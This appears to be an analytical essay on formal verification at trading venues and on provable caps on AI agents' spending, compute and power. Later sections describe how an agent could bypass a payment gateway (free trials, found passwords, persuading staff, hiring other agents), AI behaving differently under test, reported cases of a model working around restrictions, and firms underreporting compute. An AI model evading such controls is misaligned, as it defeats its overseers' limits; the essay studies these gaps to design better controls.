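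*Agentic Trading* also describes prototypes in which language models translate a firm's written risk policies into rules that software can enforce. The survey points out that this adds randomness to software that people expect to behave the same way every time. A firm could avoid most of this randomness by translating each policy once, having someone review the result, and running that fixed version. For "no more than 10% of the portfolio in any single stock", the reviewer would have to ask whether the 10% includes open orders, which prices to use, and what should happen when a price is missing.

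## How far finance has adopted formal verification, and why not further

Venues have published more of their verification work than brokers have. But most accounts of it come from Imandra or its partners, who use "formal verification" for anything from proofs about matching rules to checks on message formats. The table separates the known cases by what the tools worked on.

| Organisation | What the tools worked on | Who has described it |
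|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Matching rules of a European auction book | Imandra and its associates |
| OneChronos | Customers' bidding programs; the design of the venue's servers | The venue's founders and its SEC filing |
| Bullish | Agreement between servers; arithmetic for prices and fees | Bullish |
| Itiviti | Messages between firms and venues | Itiviti and Imandra |
| BLOX Markets | Messages between firms and a planned venue; the venue's software | BLOX Markets and Imandra |
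| Bridgewater | Permissions for data held in the cloud | Amazon and Bridgewater |
| Citi | Unknown | The website of the OCaml language |
| Unnamed European exchanges | Unknown | Imandra |

### Matching rules and bidding programs

Imandra modelled the auction book of Goldman Sachs's SIGMA X MTF in 2017 and proved "key properties about fairness and correctness", according to *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a customer story on the website of OCaml, the language Imandra uses. (An MTF, or multilateral trading facility, is roughly the European equivalent of an ATS.) According to the same story, Goldman runs the models in production to check trades as they happen. Passmore wrote in *An Introduction to the Imandra Automated Reasoning System* (2019) that Goldman was "now public" about using Imandra to design and audit some of its most complex trading algorithms.

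Neither account lists the properties checked, the assumptions behind them or any faults the checks have found. *Using formal verification to develop higher assurance, more maintainable financial software* (Kerber, Rowat and Vosloo, 2019) also cites Goldman as a user. Kerber and Rowat had founded their own verification company, so they had a reason to stress the method's success but no reason to promote Imandra.

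OneChronos, an American ATS for listed stocks, has described its work in more detail. Its customers can bid for several stocks as a package. Suppose a buyer will pay $10 for shares A and B together but only $4 for each alone, and a seller wants $8 for the pair or $5 for each. Nothing trades if the venue handles A and B separately, but as a package they can trade at any price from $8 to $10. Customers write such conditions as short programs. Writing for the venue's two founders in *Launch HN*, lpage (2022) credited Imandra with years of joint research on turning these programs into bids.

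The trading venue OneChronos says in its late-2023 filing, *ATS-N/UA*, that software checks properties of each customer's program, such as whether it finishes, before the customer can attach it to an order. The filing lists five outside service providers but not Imandra, perhaps because OneChronos runs the software itself. The founders also reported that they had model-checked the design of their servers in TLA+ and limited every customer's program to the same amount of computation.

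None of this proves that OneChronos finds the best set of trades. That search is so hard that the venue relies on heuristics and machine learning, with about 30 milliseconds for each auction. If an ordinary auction gives a better result, the venue uses that instead. Checking that a proposed set of trades respects every bid is much easier than finding the best set, and a small verified program could do it.

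### Messages and client onboarding

Much of the other known work concerns how firms connect to venues. Each exchange has its own version of the FIX message format, and the specification runs to 196 pages at the London Stock Exchange and 122 at Euronext, according to QA Financial's *Itiviti partners with Imandra to speed FIX onboarding*. Before a firm can trade, the venue tests the firm's software to check, for example, that it puts a price on every limit order and can handle a rejected cancellation. Imandra models the message rules and generates the tests from them.

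Passmore and colleagues (2020) named three financial users of Imandra: Goldman Sachs, OneChronos and Itiviti, which supplies trading software to about 2,000 clients. Itiviti (2020) announced that it would first apply Imandra to client onboarding for its FIX network. QA Financial reported that new firms can need up to six months to write their connection software, and that Itiviti and Imandra's developer expected onboarding to take hours instead. The OCaml website lists a reduction from days to hours, but only for certification. Neither source gives figures from actual clients.

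BLOX Markets chose Imandra in June 2026 for Openpool, a planned American venue for retail orders. According to Imandra (2026), a model of Openpool's messages will replace the usual written specification, and engineers will use CodeLogician to check software. Openpool is not yet operating and still needs regulatory approval, so the announcement describes plans rather than results.

The companies also promise that the message model will continuously reflect how the live system behaves. This helps firms that want to connect, but a model that follows the live system cannot reveal where that system departs from the rules. At EDGX, an accurate message model would have shown that members could send Hide Not Slide orders, which the rulebook did not show, but it might not have shown where those orders ranked.

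Imandra made its largest claim in February 2024, when it announced that its product "supervises" technology behind about 25% of European equities trading. Imandra named no exchange and did not define "supervises" in the announcement, which was reproduced in Markets Media's *AI Startup Imandra Gains Traction Across European Exchanges* (2024). The percentage measures how much trading Imandra's customers handle, so an exchange with a tenth of that trading would add ten percentage points whether Imandra had modelled its whole matching engine or only its messages.

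Even less is known about Citi. The OCaml website states only that Citi and other institutions "have followed suit" after Goldman. The hedge fund Bridgewater has used Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates access permissions into logic and can prove, for example, that no outsider can read a set of files. Zelkova protects a fund's data but does not check its trading orders.

Zelkova shows how formal verification can reach people who know nothing about it. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) explains that Amazon's storage service runs the tool on every customer's access policy. Amazon's engineers could define "no public access" once and check it for everyone. Trading venues share a few properties, such as whole-cent prices, but each has its own order types and ranking rules, so verifying another venue means redoing much of the work.

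### What the law requires of venues

American and European law require venues to test their systems but let them choose the method. In the US, Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger dark pools, among others. It requires them to have written policies reasonably designed to make their systems comply with the law and with their own rules. The policies must provide for testing every system, and every change to one, before it goes live. Venues also have to review their systems every year and report compliance failures to the SEC. The regulation therefore requires something close to conformance, but a venue can try to achieve it with ordinary tests.

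RTS 7, the EU technical standard for trading venues that accompanies the MiFID II directive, requires venues to test their trading systems before deploying or updating them. The testing methods must ensure that a system does not behave in unintended ways and can cope with stressed markets. Venues must also make their members test that their software works properly with the venue's own. This duty may help explain why Imandra has found customers for onboarding, since venues and members have to run such tests repeatedly and faster tests save money each time.

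Finance is usually contrasted with aviation, where the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires testing to a measurable level. A supplement allows manufacturers to replace some of the tests with proofs. Aesthetic Integration overstated the difference in its letter to the SEC about the IEX exchange, *Investors’ Exchange LLC Form 1 Application* (2015), when it wrote that American aviation rules require precise levels of both testing and formal verification.

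Tests of the most critical aircraft software must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a dark pool makes a trade only if the market is not crossed and the customer has not opted out. The aviation standard would require one test in which the trade goes ahead, one in which only the crossed market stops it, and one in which only the opt-out stops it. Neither Regulation SCI nor RTS 7 contains a measure like this, so Aesthetic Integration had a stronger case when it complained that no financial regulator had defined "sufficient testing" precisely.

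Chipmakers, however, adopted formal verification without a regulator's order. In 1994, Intel recalled Pentium processors with a faulty division instruction, at a cost of about $450 million, according to QA Financial's *Modelling dark pools with maths*. Its competitor AMD then brought in mathematicians to prove that its next processor had no similar fault. A company cannot easily repair a chip after selling it, whereas a venue can replace its software between trading days.

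Blockchains resemble chips in this respect, because their operators usually cannot reverse a mistaken transaction. The XRP Ledger is a blockchain with a built-in exchange. Its developer, Ripple, and the research company Common Prefix are now working to verify it, as Common Prefix describes in *Formal Verification of XRPL*. Stock exchanges, by contrast, can cancel some mistaken trades, as Nasdaq did with 76 of them in 2023. Verification can therefore be adopted without regulation, but an industry that can undo many of its errors has less reason to pay for proofs voluntarily.

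### Costs, fines and losses

The trading firm Jane Street said in June 2026 that it had avoided formal methods for 25 years, except in special cases such as hardware design. It thought proofs took too much work, even for its most critical software. Its example was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code took 25 person-years to verify. Many of Jane Street's programmers had a suitable background, so a shortage of specialists was not the main obstacle.

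At that rate, verifying a matching engine of 10,000 lines would take about 29 person-years, or nearly $9 million if a specialist costs $300,000 a year. UBS paid about $14.5 million over its dark pool. A venue that cared only about avoiding such a penalty would need to believe the proofs had a 60% chance of preventing one to justify the expense. And proofs about UBS's matching engine would not have revealed the coding error in its router or the selective disclosure.

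The settlement was a minor expense for a bank of UBS's size, but it was large compared with the fees from its pool. OneChronos charges $0.0009 a share, according to lpage. If UBS had charged the same and the average share had cost $50, its pool would have earned about $7.5 million in fees on the $416 billion it traded in the second quarter of 2014. On these rough figures, the settlement equaled about six months of the pool's fees.

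Losses from faulty software can be far larger than fines. Spending $9 million on verification would be worthwhile if it made a loss like Knight's $460 million two percentage points less likely. But a proof about Knight's new code would have left the old code running on the server that the technician missed. The limited coverage of proofs therefore explains why finance hasn't adopted verification further better than small fines alone do, since a venue can pay for a proof and remain exposed to many of the failures it fears.

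The shortage of specialists makes formal verification more expensive. When Itiviti announced its partnership with Imandra, Imandra had spent five years on research and pilots and had recently raised $5 million, about a third of what UBS paid to settle. But other industries also use few proofs. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes formal verification as rare on large commercial projects. Nethermind, which sells proofs for blockchain systems, concedes in *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* that they are not worth the cost for most software.

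### Changing rules, speed, secrecy and liability

Venues change their rules often. In its late-2023 filing alone, OneChronos changed how it breaks ties and allocates shares, and let customers choose groups of counterparties for each order. France's market regulator, the AMF, took six days to approve changes to the rules of Goldman Sachs's SIGMA X Europe (*Décision du 13 septembre 2022 relative à la modification des règles*, 2022). A new tie-breaking rule can invalidate a proof about ranking, and if experts wrote that proof by hand, somebody has to repair it.

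Automated tools reduce this problem because they can check the new version straight away. Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud business said in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) that the company now applies tools from ten years of earlier proof work to changes made by AI agents. Frequent changes also give a venue a reason to want such a check, since each change may introduce a fault.

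Speed is an obstacle mainly if the venue wants to run the verified program itself, since a model used only for tests or replay can be slow. It may still matter that the two best-known cases at stock venues, OneChronos and Goldman's auction book, both match orders in auctions, where a few microseconds make less difference than in continuous trading. Trading firms often build special hardware when software is too slow, so Jane Street's exception for hardware suggests that speed alone doesn't rule out formal verification.

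Secrecy explains limited adoption better for trading algorithms than for venues, which have to publish their rules anyway. Even then, it stops firms from publishing their algorithms but not from verifying them. OneChronos checks its customers' bidding programs while keeping them confidential. Some rules aren't secret because every bank has to follow them. *High Assurance Software for Financial Regulation and Business Platforms*, by Goldbaum, Mihaly and colleagues, describes an open project on software for such rules that involved Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Secrecy also makes adoption hard to measure, and private use may well be wider than the public record suggests.

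A precise specification could also increase a venue's legal risk. If a rule exists only in English, the venue can argue for a reading that fits its software, whereas anyone with the trading records can show a departure from an executable rule. However, Direct Edge received a $14 million penalty even though its rules were written in vague prose. Legal risk is a plausible explanation for limited adoption, but it is hard to test because a venue that preferred vague rules for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

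### Attempts to make disclosure executable

In April 2010 the SEC proposed that most issuers of asset-backed securities file a computer program with the prospectus. These securities pay investors from a pool of loans, and rules known as the waterfall set the order of payments. Suppose borrowers pay $1 million in a month. The company that collects the payments might get $20,000, senior investors the next $700,000 and junior investors the remaining $280,000. If defaults pass a threshold, the junior investors' share might go to the senior investors instead. The SEC wanted issuers to write these rules in Python so that investors could enter their own assumptions about defaults and calculate what they would receive.

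Industry objections included the cost of writing the programs and liability for mistakes in them. When the SEC adopted its reforms of these securities in August 2014, it required data on individual loans for several types of security but did not require the program. The proposal asked for much less than formal verification, since nobody would have had to prove anything about the code. It also raised the question of whether the prose or the program prevails when they disagree, which any venue with an executable rulebook would face.

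Aesthetic Integration sent its letter about IEX in November 2015, after the public comment deadline. By then, members of the public had already asked the SEC about the access that IEX's own order router would have to exchange data. The company argued that whatever the SEC required venues to disclose, it should change the format, because officials cannot run an English document and compare the result with trading data.

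The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016 without requiring an executable model, and dark pools also answer in prose on the form it introduced for them in 2018. OneChronos therefore describes its matching to the SEC in English, even though its customers write their bidding conditions in code that its software can analyse.

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed that certain automated traders keep their source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Officials could then look for the cause in the code after a disruption. Ignatovich and Passmore told QA Financial that this was the wrong approach, because firms should test automated markets before something goes wrong.

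Trading firms' main objection was that their code was a trade secret and the government might leak it. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require a vote of its commissioners or a subpoena before officials could demand code. It withdrew the whole plan in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles on how exchanges should manage the risks of electronic trading.

The CFTC could have kept firms' strategies private by asking for proofs of only a few properties, such as a maximum number of orders per second, and letting each firm run the proof checker on its own computers. Officials would still have needed a way to confirm that the code a firm had verified was the code it traded with.

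### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

Jane Street has now changed its mind and is building a formal methods team, because AI coding agents make proofs both easier to write and more useful. The agents produce a great deal of code that people have to review, and proofs can replace part of that review. When the firm explained this in June 2026, its models still needed human guidance on complex proofs, though newer ones probably need less. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected such a change and thought that culture would soon limit adoption more than technology would.

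Cheaper proofs make the biggest difference to production code. If an AI system could verify the 10,000-line matching engine for a few thousand dollars, a venue would no longer need a 60% chance of avoiding a fine to justify the expense. But a person would still have to check the question while the verifier checks the answer, as Miranda (2026) writes in *Asking the Right Question*. Even at Bullish, which already had a specification, people had to judge whether each theorem meant the same as the statement it replaced.

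People at a venue also have to decide how to handle each difference between the model and live trading. AI can speed up the investigation, but the decision has legal consequences. If proofs made up three quarters of a project's cost, making them free would still leave the other quarter to pay.

For models of matching rules, adopting the model as the official statement of a venue's rules is a greater burden than the proofs, because the venue then has to settle every ambiguity and answer for every deviation. Any exchange could have afforded the specialist work. Aesthetic Integration spent less than a week modelling UBS's filing, and a full week from a specialist paid $300,000 a year costs about $6,000.

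## Applying the same methods to limits on AI systems' spending, compute and power

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people can also use them to limit AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of the riskiest AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, much as makers of aircraft and medical devices have to meet strict standards. They consider tests insufficient because testers can miss a serious failure and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

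Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The specification corresponds to the property checked for a venue, and the verifier to a tool such as Imandra. The world model is much more ambitious than a formal model of a venue, which covers the venue's own rules. It has to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification. If the specification is that the system never harms anyone, somebody has to define harm and causation formally and model how people react to what the system does.

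A resource cap avoids most of this. "Spend at most $1,000" is a numerical limit that software can enforce at the point of payment. The proof covers every request the AI system could make, so nobody has to understand the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a system to have a guarantee while the AI inside it remains a black box. One of their examples is a data centre that has to comply with legal caps on compute. They also recommend starting with simple cases, such as AI hardware that stops working after a set time or has a remote kill switch.

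### Three caps

| | An agent's spending | A cluster's compute budget | A site's power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | Bills and payment records | Log of chip-hours | Electricity meter at the grid connection |
| Enforcement point | Payment gateway that holds the only credentials | Scheduler that assigns jobs to chips | Power limits on each server, with circuit breakers behind them |
| Invariant | Money spent plus money reserved for unbilled purchases ≤ cap | Chip-hours used plus chip-hours reserved for running jobs ≤ budget | Sum of the maximum draws of everything switched on ≤ limit |
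| What the model must assume | Every payment goes through the gateway and has a known maximum | The log covers every chip, and the scheduler can stop any job | The maximum draws are right, and the site has no other supply |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses, with the owner, type of chip and kind of work for each job. Caps on training are usually expressed in arithmetic operations, so the formal model has to convert operations to chip-hours. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that in practice. To guarantee that a job stays under its cap, the conversion has to use the maximum. A budget of 10²⁶ operations then allows 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours. The scheduler must stop the job at that point, although the job has probably performed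 only 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If engineers switch to a less precise number format in which the chip runs twice as fast, the assumed maximum is wrong and the proof no longer applies.

Power is a rate, so the software does not have to keep a running total. Suppose a site may draw 20 megawatts, each server has a built-in limit of 10 kilowatts, and cooling adds at most 30%. The site can then safely run 1,538 servers. If the servers average only 7 kilowatts, the site will draw about 14 megawatts, and the operator will have reason to install more servers and slow them down whenever the site's power draw approaches the limit. The proof must then also cover how quickly the servers slow down.

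The reading interval matters too, because averaging can hide short peaks. If a site draws 30 megawatts for five minutes and 15 megawatts for the next ten, a meter that averages over 15 minutes will show 20 megawatts. The meter also does not measure power supplied by generators, batteries and solar panels on the site's side of it.

### Four agents and $1,000

AI agents have already run up large bills by accident. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent $47,000 asking each other for clarification for eleven days. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about 21 frameworks for building agents.

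Suppose a user gives a coordinating agent $1,000 for a research project. The coordinator passes $400 each to agents A and B, and A passes $150 to a sub-agent, A1. The agents buy data from suppliers who bill them later, so before sending each order, the payment gateway reserves the most the purchase could cost. The table shows how many dollars each agent still has available.

| Event | Coordinator | A | A1 | B | Reserved | Spent |
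|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User issues the budget | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinator gives A and B 400 each | 200 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives A1 150 | 200 | 250 | 150 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 orders data costing at most 120; no reply arrives | 200 | 250 | 30 | 400 | 120 | 0 |
| B orders data costing at most 400 | 200 | 250 | 30 | 0 | 520 | 0 |
| B gets a bill for 380 | 200 | 250 | 30 | 20 | 120 | 380 |
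| A1 gets a bill for 90, two days late | 200 | 250 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 470 |

Every row adds up to $1,000. A delegation moves money from one agent to another, an order moves its maximum cost to "reserved", and a bill moves the actual cost to "spent" and returns the rest. Each event only moves money, so by induction the total never changes. The gateway refuses any order or delegation that would take a balance below zero, so the agents can never spend more than $1,000. The reasoning is the same as for a broker's position limit, with unpaid bills in place of open orders.

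The agents could overspend if A1's order gets no reply. If the gateway gave up after an hour and returned the $120 to A1, the agents could spend the full $1,000 on other purchases, and the late bill for A1's order would bring the total to $1,090. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example in which agents with a budget for two payments make three. Under the paper's rules, a reservation never expires. The money stays locked until a trustworthy record shows what happened to the order, or permanently if nobody can find out.

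Zhu and Wang's version of the invariant has more categories than the table:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

"In transit" money is on its way from one agent to another. "Quarantined" money belongs to orders that the gateway may have sent but whose outcome is unknown. "Committed" money has been spent, and "forfeited" money has been written off. The equation describes only the accounts, so a second condition requires every real-world payment to match exactly one entry in them. Without that condition, the books could balance even if an agent made a payment that was never recorded.

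Delegation can also lead to overspending. If A lets A1 spend $150 without reducing its own $400 balance, the two can spend $550. Khan's software prevents this with Rust, a programming language whose compiler can enforce that a value has only one owner. A program that copies a budget, or uses it after passing it on, does not compile. In Khan's experiment with several agents, a carelessly written program overspent in all 30 runs, while three careful ones, including an ordinary Python counter with a lock, never did. With a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as the Rust software.

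Suppose A and B both hire the same specialist, and each gives it a reference to the same $100 that the coordinator has set aside. The specialist has $100 to spend, but a program that added the two references together would let it spend $200. Zhu and Wang therefore make the software track where each unit of the budget came from. They also prove that agents who lose contact with each other cannot all keep access to unassigned money. During such a break, the coordinator's remaining $200 is safe to spend only if one agent owns it. For the same reason, a broker with distant gateways divides its limit between them.

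All of this depends on knowing the maximum cost of a purchase. A limit order for shares sets a maximum, but a call to a language model often doesn't, because providers charge by the token (a short piece of text) and nobody knows how many tokens an answer will need until the model has finished. Ye and Tan's monitor checks spending between calls, so it can stop an agent only after an expensive call has finished. In one of their 50 trials, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. They report no violations of their rule for dividing budgets, but this means only that the allowances never added up to more than the total.

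Khan's software instead reserves a high estimate of each call's cost before making the call. The default estimate is four to six times the actual cost. If it were five times the actual cost, an agent with $400 could have only about $80 worth of unbilled work in progress. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because their providers also bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which the limit on output does not cover.

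Caps may also affect how well agents perform. Ye and Tan gave two agents 70 programming problems, once with a budget and a maximum of three rounds of revision, and once with no budget and a maximum of six rounds. Under the tighter limits, the agents used 90% fewer tokens on average and solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% under the looser ones. With so few problems, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be an effect of the tighter limits.

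### What current systems guarantee

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells a service for running AI agents called AgentCore. A gateway between the agents and the outside world blocks every request to use a tool unless a policy permits it. The policies are written in Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits, since it makes mistakes and attackers can manipulate it.

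Customers can write policies in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. A proof tool then checks for mistakes, such as policies that permit everything, permit nothing, or conflict with each other. It can also compare a new set of policies with the old one. In one of AWS's examples, a shop bars bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and somebody then limits the bar to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule would have refused, although the added condition makes it look stricter. The tool reports that the new set is more permissive.

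Cedar's Lean proofs and the random tests of its production code give a customer good reason to believe that the gateway decides each request as the policies require. The proofs do not show that the policies express what the customer wants. For example, the English version of a sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

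The same line of code accepts a refund of −$1,000, because a negative number is below 500. Whether this does any damage depends on the refund tool. The limit also applies to each request separately, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a budget. An agent could issue a hundred refunds of $499, paying out $49,900, without breaking it. Cedar policies cannot keep a running total, because the language excludes operations that store data. A customer could add one with custom code that runs before or after each tool call. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this option. But Cedar's proofs do not cover that code, and it could easily approve two simultaneous requests that together exceed the limit, as a broker's gateways can.

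Some policies also rely on the agent for facts. Another AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes the date from the agent's request. If the language model gets the date wrong, the gateway may approve a refund on a two-year-old order. To prevent this, the shop would have to take the date from its own records. Similarly, AWS takes a customer's membership tier from a sign-in token that the language model cannot change.

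Payment mandates, another way to limit agents that buy things, are signed records of what the user has authorised, such as running shoes for up to $120. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses them. The signature lets a shop or bank detect a forged or altered mandate, but it does not track total spending. Zhu and Wang describe the same gap in AIP, a system that gives agents signed tokens with a dollar ceiling. An agent can pass on a token with an equal or lower ceiling, but the ceiling does not fall as money is spent, so two sub-agents with $500 tokens could spend $1,000 between them unless other software keeps count. A prepaid wallet does limit total spending, because payments fail once it is empty.

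| System | What it guarantees | What somebody else has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar at Amazon's gateway | Each request gets the decision that the policies require (proved for the model, tested for the code) | All tools are behind the gateway, the inputs are true, and something keeps a running total |
| Signed payment mandates | Nobody can alter the authorisation unnoticed | Payments under all copies stay within the total |
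| Khan's Rust software | A program cannot copy a budget or spend it twice | The provider reports usage truthfully, and the estimates are high enough |
| Ye and Tan's contracts | Allowances never exceed the parent's budget, and an agent over its limit makes no more calls | No single call is very expensive |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | Possible charges stay within the budget despite crashes and lost messages | Every payment goes through the gateway, and receipts are genuine |

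The guarantees in the middle column are mostly simple, and Khan describes the cap as one line of arithmetic. Most of what went wrong at Knight Capital and Citigroup would belong in the right-hand column. None of the three research papers offers evidence from wide use. Zhu and Wang checked their protocol on small cases and by deliberately crashing two programs on a test system, and they make no claims about production deployment.

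### How an AI system differs from a trading venue

Formal models suit a matching engine because it is deterministic, every trade on the venue passes through it, and the venue records every order. An AI system may have none of these features.

An AI system's unpredictability is the least important difficulty in verifying limits on it. A broker's position limit holds whatever orders traders send, and proving this doesn't require a model of how traders think. A payment gateway can be just as deterministic when its requests come from a language model, even if those requests are aimed at overspending.

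But the proof covers only requests made to the gateway, and a capable AI system might attack the gateway or find a way round it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. An AI system could also look for other routes without being malicious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

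A broker has only a few connections to the market, and orders have still bypassed its checks. An agent with a web browser has far more ways around its limits. It could sign up for a free trial, use a password it finds in a file, ask an employee with a company card to buy something, or hire another company's agent that has its own budget. None of these would appear in the ledger. A model of the gateway would not reveal them either, as with Hide Not Slide on EDGX.

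Whether a limit can be proved therefore depends on how it is worded. A tool can prove that "the project account pays out at most $1,000." Most users want something much closer to "the agent causes at most $1,000 of spending," but proving that requires a model of everyone the agent can influence. An operator can narrow the gap between the two properties by running the agent on a network that reaches only the gateway, and a tool can prove from the network's settings that no other connection exists. However, this makes the agent much less useful, and it can still persuade whoever reads its output to spend money.

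Metering is also less complete than in a market. Dean and Larsen expect companies under pressure to find ways to cheat on a compute log, and they worry most about work done on outside computers and research that a company labels as something else. They conclude that the basic version of their scheme could not verify a slowdown in AI development, but they argue that with additional measures auditors could limit the error to about 6%.

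If a company had a million of the chips described earlier and six per cent of them went uncounted, those 60,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. That error might be acceptable for a cap on the company's total use, but it would not be for a cap on the size of any single training run.

A power meter can provide an independent check on a site's log of server use, as a second source of prices would for a dark pool. Suppose a site draws 13 megawatts while its log shows 700 servers in use, each needing at most 13 kilowatts with cooling. Those servers would use at most 9.1 megawatts, so the auditor should ask what used the remaining 3.9 or more, which is enough to run another 300 servers. The comparison cannot detect work done on computers elsewhere.

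Outsiders also need access to the records. Trading venues have to keep records for regulators, but AI companies have mostly chosen for themselves what to disclose about compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

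### The argument over world models

Sceptics of formal guarantees for AI concentrate on the world model. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough to derive a strong guarantee about what an AI system will do. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes this argument about biology, where the models that some proposals need are "wildly past the state of the art". The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

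Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, and one of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a property proved from it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guaranteed probability falls quickly. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is 37% after a thousand steps. To keep it at 99.9% over the same number of steps, the error rate would have to be one in a million, and somebody would have to justify that figure.

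They also reply that an AI system has to make reliable plans to be seriously dangerous, so if such a system can exist, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to find one route that works may not be accurate enough to support a guarantee about every route. The AI system's knowledge might also be in a form that no human can inspect.

Another reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The gaps in Direct Edge's sliding rule are an example from finance that supports this. This is a good reason to write models, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

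Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, takes a different approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He describes a neural network that had learned to add. Researchers used software to analyze the network and produce a Python program that does the same thing, then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example but concludes that a law could require quantitative safety limits for AI with general human-level abilities, as the law does for drugs. The proof relied on an exact definition of addition, and harm has no such definition, so the example doesn't show that limits on harm can be proved.

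Sceptics and supporters have also debated why industry uses formal methods so little. Sceptics regard this as evidence of practical limits that engineers have understood for decades. Supporters accept that it is some evidence, but they expect AI to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more dangerous, which would make proofs easier to produce and more necessary. Bullish's 26 proofs in 17 hours show that supporters have been right about proofs becoming easier to produce. But those proofs concerned software that the company had already specified, so they are little evidence of whether anyone can model biology or human behaviour.

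Much of this dispute does not affect a narrow resource cap. Verifying a payment gateway requires a model of accounts, messages and crashes, and people have built such models for decades. The sceptics' objection applies again when the cap is meant to cover everything an AI system causes other people to spend.

### When a cap holds and misses its purpose

Laws and proposed agreements limit or track compute mainly as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a "frontier" model.

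In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which contains figures that weaken this link. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable in the world. He also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with less compute, had driven most of the growth in capabilities. Models could therefore have kept improving all year under a cap of 10²⁶ operations per model, even with a perfect meter and a verified scheduler. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years the same cap would permit abilities that had once taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

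backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Compute caps would still slow research, since companies also use compute to develop the better methods, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A power cap has the same weakness as a compute cap and another of its own, because chips that do twice as much work per watt double the compute that the site can use.

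Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people make it a target. They warn that a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable AI system is optimising against it. For compute limits, the companies that train models would do much of the optimising.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of capability than compute is, but it does not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan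 warned that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own risks.

Dean and Larsen would instead limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. In their illustration, this share falls from 66% to 20%. This property fits the purpose much better, and its arithmetic is no harder to verify. But somebody has to decide which jobs count, and they admit they cannot define the category sharply. They would have AI systems and people classify the jobs, and would count research that improves both safety and capabilities. If a company labelled such research as pure safety work, a verified program would add up the chip-hours correctly but report a share that was too low.
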